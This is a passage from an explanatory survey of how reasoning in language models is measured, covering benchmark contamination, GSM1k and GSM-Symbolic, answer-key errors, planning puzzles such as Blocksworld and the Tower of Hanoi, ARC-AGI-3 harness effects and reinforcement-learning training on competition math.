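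The method detects exact copies well but often misses reworded ones. Suppose the training data includes a 200-character test problem with one character changed in the middle. A random 50-character string from the problem excludes the changed character about two-thirds of the time, so there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the three strings matches. If someone changes a name or number every 40 characters, every string includes a change and the search finds no match.

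Contamination does not always raise a score. OpenAI found that 39% of the LSAT (US law-school admission test) questions it gave GPT-4 were in the model's training data, yet the model's estimated score rose from 163 to 169 when it excluded those questions. The remaining questions may have been easier.

Outsiders cannot search private training data, but for many models they can measure how strongly the model expects the text of a test problem. The usual measure is the average log-likelihood per character,

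(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where c is the number of characters in the problem and p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A model that has trained on a text usually finds it more predictable. Some ordinary sentences are predictable anyway, so researchers compare the result with other models, or compare a benchmark's training problems with its test problems.

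A third approach examines only a model's performance, not its training data. If a model does much better on the public test than on new problems of the same difficulty, its public score is inflated, whatever the cause. But it is hard to make the two sets equally difficult. ConStat, a method that Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2024, corrects for differences in difficulty by using other models as a reference. If models that score 70% on the new problems usually score 72% on the public ones, then a model that scores 70% on the new problems and 82% on the public ones has a public score inflated by about 10 points.

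### A thousand new grade-school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), from the data-labeling company Scale AI, is the most careful comparison of this kind for GSM8K. The team had people write a new test, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. The team then discarded problems until the answer sizes matched those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205 problems.

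To check that GSM1k matched GSM8K, the team showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and offered a reward for picking out the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In another test, 14 people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both sets, but they solved too few problems to show much of a gap.

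Some newer models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The first version of the paper gave a maximum of 13. For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is about 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain an 8-point gap but could easily explain a 2-point one. Related models also tended to show the same pattern, with nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models doing better on GSM8K. Several little-known models near the top of Hugging Face's public leaderboard did too.

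The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or a strong model may learn to solve such problems in general, so that having seen some of them makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model alone.

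They also found that GSM8K's text tended to be more predictable to models with larger gaps, but the strength of the link is unclear. The paper's abstract gives a squared rank correlation of 0.36, while the analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would make the square only 0.13. The reported p-value of 0.03 fits the weaker correlation better, since a correlation of 0.6 would reach it with only about 13 models. On average, each additional point of gap went with a rise of 0.012 in log-likelihood per character, which makes a model about 11 times as likely to produce the exact text of a 200-character problem.

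The exceptions suggest that leaked problems are only part of the explanation. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model trained with a step verifier, had one of the largest gaps even though GSM8K's text was not especially predictable to it. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their public training data includes a few GSM8K problems and the benchmark's text was very predictable to them. A developer can inflate a score without any leak by collecting training problems that resemble the test, or by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best on it.

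Scale AI initially kept GSM1k private so that it would not leak too. On the company's *Math* leaderboard, where people read each response to find the final answer, seven models scored between 94.7% and 96.6%, with margins of error just over one point. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. It had promised to release the problems by June of that year, and *gsm1k* is now a public dataset, so newer models may have trained on it.

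### Old problems with new numbers

Changing old problems is a faster way to test for memorization than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 50 tests of 100 problems, and ran 25 models on them.

In one of the original problems, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, so the tube holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. The template allows a version with 70 blocks, 45 animals, 60 rings and 285 toys, where the answer is 285 − 70 − 45 − 60 = 110. A model that solves the first problem by reasoning should set up the second in the same way.

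The team also made problems longer. In a basic template, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces the price to $18. A fourth set of problems adds a clause that has no effect on the answer. The table gives the results for six of the models.

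| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

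Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They pointed out that most models did worse with new numbers, and that a single model's score could vary by 12 to 15 points among the 50 tests even though the solutions required the same steps. Changing only the names had less effect.

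The results for OpenAI's models do not fit this conclusion well. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points with new names and numbers, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did about as well with two added clauses as without them. The small models scored much lower on the longer problems, but a longer solution gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and the discount clause requires a new kind of step. A small Phi model trained on 10,000 problems with one added clause improved slightly on those but got worse on problems with two.

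### How much of the drop is chance or arithmetic?

Chance could explain much of the variation among the 50 tests. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) treated each answer as a weighted coin toss. Under that assumption, Gemma2-9b-it, with 79.1% accuracy, would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points across tests of 100 problems. Its actual standard deviation was only 3.0 points, probably because some templates are always easy for a model and others always hard.

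The drop in scores from the original problems to the new versions is also uncertain, because there were only 100 originals, which gives a standard error of 3 or 4 points on the original score for most of the better small models. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better.

Even some of these four results are doubtful. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the new problems, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score. These duplicates look like copying errors, and they account for one of the three significant drops and the only significant gain.

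Testing many models together gives somewhat better evidence of a decline. Ivanova and colleagues chose seven models from different families or developers' product lines, to avoid counting near-duplicates twice, and found a drop across the group (p = 0.023 for the largest models and 0.039 for the smallest, in one-sided tests). The drop could still come from harder arithmetic. In the toy problem, the template allows answers from 85 to 200 bouncy balls, while the original answer was 14. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost overall, although it comes from a single template.

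Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four equations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic errors would then explain about 2 of the 8 points that this model lost.

They replied to the statistical criticism mainly by arguing that someone who truly understands a problem will solve every version of it, so answers should not be modeled as coin tosses. On this view, any variation in results when only the names change is a sign of weak understanding. They also accepted that the results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument is strongest for the name changes, because these leave the arithmetic unchanged. But it requires near-perfect consistency, and they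 did not test whether schoolchildren achieve that.

A later study reran the experiment and separated these explanations. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested 20 of the open models and fitted the equation

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + uₜ + β₁V + β₂γ.

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, uₜ lets each template have its own difficulty, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The last term, γ, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem, about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.7 for the version with 285 toys. If new versions are harder only because their numbers are larger, β₁ should be close to zero once the equation includes γ.

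When the equation left out γ, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20, so some of the drops are probably real. The new versions contained larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Adding γ made the drop insignificant for four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the instructions. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. A small Gemma model's drop disappeared when it first listed the given quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only two models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

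The study's test, based on 100 original problems, can easily miss a drop of a few points, so an insignificant result does not show that there was no drop. The study was also limited to 20 models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, the models that failed did so for different reasons, which is hard to reconcile with one general defect.

Results in English may also underestimate the problem. *MGSM-Pro*, by Kosei Uemura of the Montreal institute Mila and others, applied the same method in nine languages. In many of the languages with little training text, changing the digits caused large drops in performance. For MATH, Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues (2024) wrote programs that generate new versions of the problems. Their results suggested substantial contamination even in leading models, but the same caution applies because new numbers can also make a competition problem harder.

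### Clauses that should not matter

The irrelevant clauses produced by far the largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic*, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that these drops were significant for all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

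Freda Shi and colleagues had found a similar weakness in 2023 with GSM-IC, a test that added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. They treated it mostly as a prompting problem, and reduced it by telling the model to ignore irrelevant information and by taking the most common of several answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the weakness went deeper. Most models still did not improve when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Solved examples that contained irrelevant clauses but did not use them also failed to help either of the two models the team reported on. The team did not try telling the models that some information might not matter.

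Another explanation for these mistakes is that people seldom mention a fact in a word problem for no reason, so a solver may reasonably assume that the small kiwis are meant to affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea on GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the retest used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study.

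GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of the 945. One rejected clause mentioned that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season, which might leave a reader unsure which weight to use. One accepted clause offered a discount on orders larger than the one in the problem. On the 117 accepted problems, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

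The wording of the clauses, rather than improvements in newer models, must account for most of this difference, because the retest used the same version of GPT-4o that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* appeared. But the filter may have made the test too easy. If one strong language model classifies a clause as irrelevant, other models probably will too. When a second model filtered the same clauses, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous clauses is uncertain, although the drop was insignificant with either selection. With only 117 problems, the retest could also miss a drop of 3 or 4 points.

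Ambiguous wording does not explain every mistake in the original study. Another problem gives today's prices for some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much Liam should pay now. The wording leaves little doubt that he should pay today's total of $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. The 2024 models made errors of this kind, but without the original problems nobody can say what share of the 65-point drops these errors caused.

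### Errors in the answer key

As models approached 100% on GSM8K, mistakes in the test itself began to matter more. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that 1.7% of problems were faulty, which would be about 22 in the test. In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT ran several leading models on the whole test and read every problem on which a model disagreed with the answer key. They removed 110 problems, most of them because the wording was ambiguous or contradictory, and corrected the answers to 10 others, together about 9% of the test. They called the cleaned version GSM8K-Platinum.

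Cleaning GSM8K changed how the leading models compared. On the original test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later reasoning model, each had 45 answers marked wrong. On the cleaned version, Llama had 17 and Claude had 2. Most of the errors counted on the original test were therefore due to faults in the test, which hid the difference between the two models. Part of GSM8K's saturation came from its flawed answer key, and a better key could still separate strong models for a while.

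Such errors are hard to avoid even with paid writers and several rounds of checking. Scale AI had workers solve the first 2,108 problems written for GSM1k a second time, and discarded about a third because the new answers didn't match the writers'. FrontierMath, a much harder set of research-level problems, has also had faulty answers.

Models can also keep missing a few disputed questions after a benchmark is no longer useful. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one GSM8K question. Epoch AI called it something of a trick question, probably by accident, and noted that people get it wrong too. The group compares such misses to human cognitive biases and finds them increasingly rare. These misses are evidence that a model is not infallible, but one accidental trick question is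 weak evidence about how it reasons.

### Inflated scores or absent reasoning?

GSM1k tested the belief that a model with a high GSM8K score could solve new grade-school problems equally well. This was false for several families of small open models and roughly true for the leading ones. Anyone choosing between two small models in 2024 could not rely on a lead of a few points on GSM8K, because one of them might score 8 points lower on new problems. A similar question later arose about MATH-500 and the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

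Results on GSM1k are evidence against the other belief, that language models only match patterns and do not reason at all. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps toward a "novel" goal. GSM1k is a fair test of this because no model could have memorized problems that did not yet exist. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model with over 25 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even the most overfit models, those whose GSM8K scores were most inflated, could reason.

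A model could score well without memorizing individual answers if it had learned a few hundred types of word problem and could solve new examples of each. GSM1k would not reveal this, because Scale AI designed it to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible. It therefore remains unclear whether success on math problems shows logical reasoning, an inference Bean and colleagues had questioned. Changing the names and numbers cannot settle this either, because the type of problem stays the same. Settling it requires tasks whose rules or structure differ from those of school math.

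## 2022 to 2026: planning puzzles and games test whether the ability is general

Planning puzzles, unlike school math word problems, require the solver to keep track of a changing state. The quantities in a word problem stay fixed, and the solver may do any calculation at any time. In a planning puzzle, the solver chooses a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, and each action changes which actions are possible next. The solver has to obey the constraints at every step and, if something goes wrong, find a new route to the goal from the current state.

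### A problem with three blocks

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another block. It holds one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

Suppose a yellow block sits on a red one, and a blue block stands alone. The goal is to have red on blue and blue on yellow. A tempting start is to set yellow aside and put red on blue, which achieves half of the goal. But blue now has red on top of it, so the hand cannot move blue onto yellow without undoing that work. The shortest plan builds the tower from the bottom:

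1. Unstack yellow from red.
2. Put yellow down.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on yellow.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

A program grades a plan by carrying out each action in turn, and it accepts any legal plan that reaches the goal. This is stricter than final-answer grading, because one illegal action makes the whole plan fail.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of planning problems built by a team mostly from Arizona State University. The team considered GSM8K and similar tests too shallow to show whether a model can plan. The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them when the prompt included one solved example, far below its 92.0% on GSM8K.

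PlanBench also tests some parts of planning separately. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of legal actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right 31.8% of the time. Losing track of the state is enough to spoil a plan, so it probably explains many of the failures. GPT-4 did better when a block unexpectedly moved partway through a plan. It found a new plan in 48.1% of cases, perhaps because the steps already taken had brought the blocks closer to the goal.

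### The same problems with the names changed

A model may know from its training text that people stack blocks and unstack them. To remove this help, PlanBench includes a "mystery" version that replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading words or random strings. The solutions stay the same, and an ordinary planning program finds them just as easily. With one example, GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the mystery problems. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back, it solved only 10%, as Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

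That paper also tested OpenAI's first reasoning models within a week of their release. The table lists the paper's results from prompts without a solved example next to the scores on 100 GSM8K problems from Apple's GSM-Symbolic study.

| Model | GSM8K | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 97.8% | 52.8% |

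The three GSM8K scores are too close to tell apart, since each has a standard error of about 2 points, while the Blocksworld scores differ by as much as 62 points. GSM8K didn't separate the models partly because it was saturated. A harder math test might have ranked them correctly, but it is less clear that any math score would have shown how much o1-preview depended on familiar names.

o1-preview had other weaknesses. With freshly generated random strings, which could not have leaked into its training data, its score fell to 37.3%. On 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 actions, it solved 23.6%. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 of them and wrote a full plan for 54. Formatting probably explains few of these failures, because the team used a second model to convert o1-preview's plans into standard notation. The drop was not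 peculiar to blocks either. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview solved 94% of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, and 52% after the team renamed everything.

Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 Blocksworld problems in about a quarter of a second each. Anyone who only needs a plan would do better to have the model call such a planner. PlanBench measures how well the model plans on its own.

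Since then, the gap between ordinary and renamed problems has nearly closed for the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, including warehouse puzzles and Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The second column of results shows performance when every name in the tasks was replaced with a random string.

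| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after the renaming, a drop small enough that chance could explain much of it. It often identified a familiar puzzle behind the random names, which might have let it use what it had memorized. But it did this in only four of the eight domains, and by Corrêa and colleagues' counts, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four and seven fewer in the others. Recognizing the puzzle therefore doesn't seem to have helped much. The model did write far more reasoning after the renaming, so the usual names had still made the tasks easier.

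Weaker models may still depend on the names used in a problem. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld and left the problems otherwise unchanged. One model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. It wrote more malformed and illegal actions but never refused to answer.

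The size of a plan is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team asked Gemini 3 Pro to collect blocks from many towers and stack them in one. For n goal blocks in separate towers, the shortest plan has

2 × (total number of blocks above the goal blocks) + 2(n − 1)

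actions. With 100 goal blocks and three blocks above each, that is 600 + 198 = 798 actions, but the method never changes: clear each goal block and add it to the new tower. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. When the team described the same problems as abstract graphs, failures began at around 90 goal blocks and became consistent after 150.

Bohnet and colleagues describe the model as tracking the optimum with near-perfect precision, but report that it solved only about 58% of the standard set and found the shortest plan for 21%. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing one could disturb the other, the model solved about as many problems but found the shortest plan for only 10%. It was more reliable at carrying out a long routine than at adapting the routine to save moves.

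### Long calculations and small errors

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of the belief that language models have a general difficulty with many-step problems. It studied three tasks made of simple steps: multiplication, a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to match houses with their owners and pets, and a problem in which the solver picks numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two that are next to each other. For the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4.

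GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones. Training on written-out steps didn't fix this.

Dziri and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that models match fragments of a problem to fragments from their training data. For example, a model can learn to get the last digit of 347 × 286 from 7 × 6 = 42 without being able to do the rest of the multiplication. Claude used a similar shortcut to find the last digit of 36 + 59. The second explanation is that errors build up over many steps.

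Under the second explanation, the model could understand the method fully and still fail. A person who understands long multiplication also makes more mistakes with longer numbers. GPT-4's failures at multiplication are compatible with its high score on GSM8K, where the numbers are smaller and the solutions are short. A calculator would have removed these failures but would not have helped with the logic puzzles.

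The failure on larger problems after so much training is better evidence for the first explanation, since a model that had learned the general procedure should have solved at least some of them. The paper also suggested that transformers (the kind of network behind these models) may be inherently limited on such tasks, but that goes further than its GPT-3 result supports. Later models write much longer chains of thought, which gives them more computation for each problem.

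### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made the same argument about reasoning models. It gave two reasons to distrust math benchmarks. The models tested did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam, so the 2024 problems may have leaked into training data. On MATH-500, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when both could use the same number of tokens, so that result did not show whether the reasoning models had learned anything new.

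The team therefore chose four puzzles whose size it could control:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to trade places by sliding or jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
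- Blocks World is another version of the stacking puzzle.

On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models beat the ordinary ones, a difference that had not appeared on MATH-500. But on every puzzle, their accuracy dropped to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

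The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi makes a sharp drop less surprising. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 aside, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Ten disks need 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is

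0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

The same model would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks and less than 2% of the time with twelve. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make scores collapse suddenly, just as it produced the sudden jumps debated in the argument over emergence.

The first replies focused on the length of the answers and on the puzzles themselves. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple had scored models as failing these cases. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long." When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens.

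The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Apple dropped those cases in a revised version. The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. The solution would not exceed the limit until 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine. Apple's revision reports that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would have made correct moves until it stopped. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no truncation in its own Tower of Hanoi tests.

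The program shows that the models knew the method, but they could have recalled it because the puzzle and its solution are well known. Apple made this point when it explained why it had not allowed tools. A model that can write the program but cannot carry out its steps has a problem with execution, which would also explain why giving it the procedure did not help.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although the model had to give only a few moves per answer, it still began to fail at around eight disks. The length of a single answer therefore can't be the whole cause, but accumulated errors could be, because one bad move at any stage still ruined the attempt. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making an illegal move, which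 is harder to explain by small mistakes.

On River Crossing, the same model solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. As in Blocksworld, the number of moves was a bad measure of difficulty. Apple's results had already suggested this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. These failures remain the best evidence in Apple's paper for a weakness in planning, because the puzzle is solvable and its solution is short. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the failures may reflect unfamiliarity, since larger versions of the puzzle are probably rare on the web.

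The 36% calculation is too simple in one respect, because the error rate per move must have increased with the size of the puzzle. A rate of about 2% would put the typical first mistake near move 40, as Apple observed with eight disks. But the same rate would give only a 53% chance of solving the five-disk tower, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate fits such results poorly and proposed another formula. They assume that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long task until they push the model to a wrong token. The formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which errors can plausibly go. When q is 2, it reduces to

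accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If accuracy is 90% at some length, it falls to 44% at twice that length and 13% at four times. A constant error rate would give 81% and 66%. The steeper curve looks like a collapse, although nothing in the model changes at any particular length.

The formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi and a calculation with many nested steps. It failed completely in one case, and a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit well even if the theory behind it is wrong. The theory also explains a result that Apple used against its critics. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when Apple removed the randomness from the model's choice of tokens, which would eliminate unlucky random choices but not errors in attention.

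*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) later described a system that divided the Tower of Hanoi into small steps, each handled by a separate call to a language model. It completed more than a million moves, enough for 20 disks and far beyond the sizes in dispute. This is evidence against a fundamental barrier, although the system, not the model, managed the sequence of steps. Apple's more modest finding still holds that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long routine in one attempt, even when they had the instructions. Their math scores did not show this weakness, because an AIME solution is far shorter than 255 moves and the grader checks only the final number.

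Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object that very long puzzles test bookkeeping more than reasoning. They instead used short logical proofs that a program can check line by line. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, finished in the bottom half of 24 models. On one set of proofs it scored 6%, while o3, which it had slightly beaten on the AIME, scored 22%. Here a high math score did not predict performance on problems that were short and did not depend on familiar words, although the unusual proof notation may have lowered some models' scores.

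### Games with unknown rules

All of these puzzles come with complete rules, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, gives the player none. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and then plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games before release, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

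In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses older parts of a long conversation. The two scores used different amounts of reasoning, so a fair comparison of the harnesses uses scores from the same row of this table.

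| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest without it. Most of the failures in the standard harness therefore came from lost working memory rather than an inability to discover the rules. ARC Prize still values the standard harness because it tests every company's models the same way, and expects a future general AI to succeed with it. The adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

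A third setup let the model run its own programs, which neither harness allowed. Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added code to predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such help.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months. The blogger Simon Willison noted that the benchmark had only come out in March. By November 20, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the test no longer separated the leading models.

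When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. The math score would have predicted that result well, but not the same model's result without the adapter. Even a closely related test could mislead, since GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles without interaction, before scoring 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

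ARC-AGI-3 also lacks the adaptive opponents found in strategic games. Its guards and patrols follow fixed rules, so a player who works them out can predict every move. In poker or a negotiation, the best move depends on what the other side believes and may be hiding, and the other side can change its behavior once it notices a pattern. Solving an ARC game or a math problem is not direct evidence that a model can handle such an opponent.

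## 2024 to 2026: competition math becomes training material

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the reasoning models in those planning tests, learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. Their developers presented the results largely through AIME scores. Researchers had used competition problems mainly to measure models, but now they also routinely trained models on problems of the same kind.

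### A reward for the right answer

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and said the model would place among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and rewarded it for correct final answers without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the majority vote among its sampled answers raised that to 86.7%.

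R1-Zero also began to write longer solutions, check its work, and try other approaches. In one solution, an intermediate version stopped partway through its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment," and started again. The released model, R1, has a more conversational style that came partly from a few thousand rewritten examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer technical version, warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much and is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

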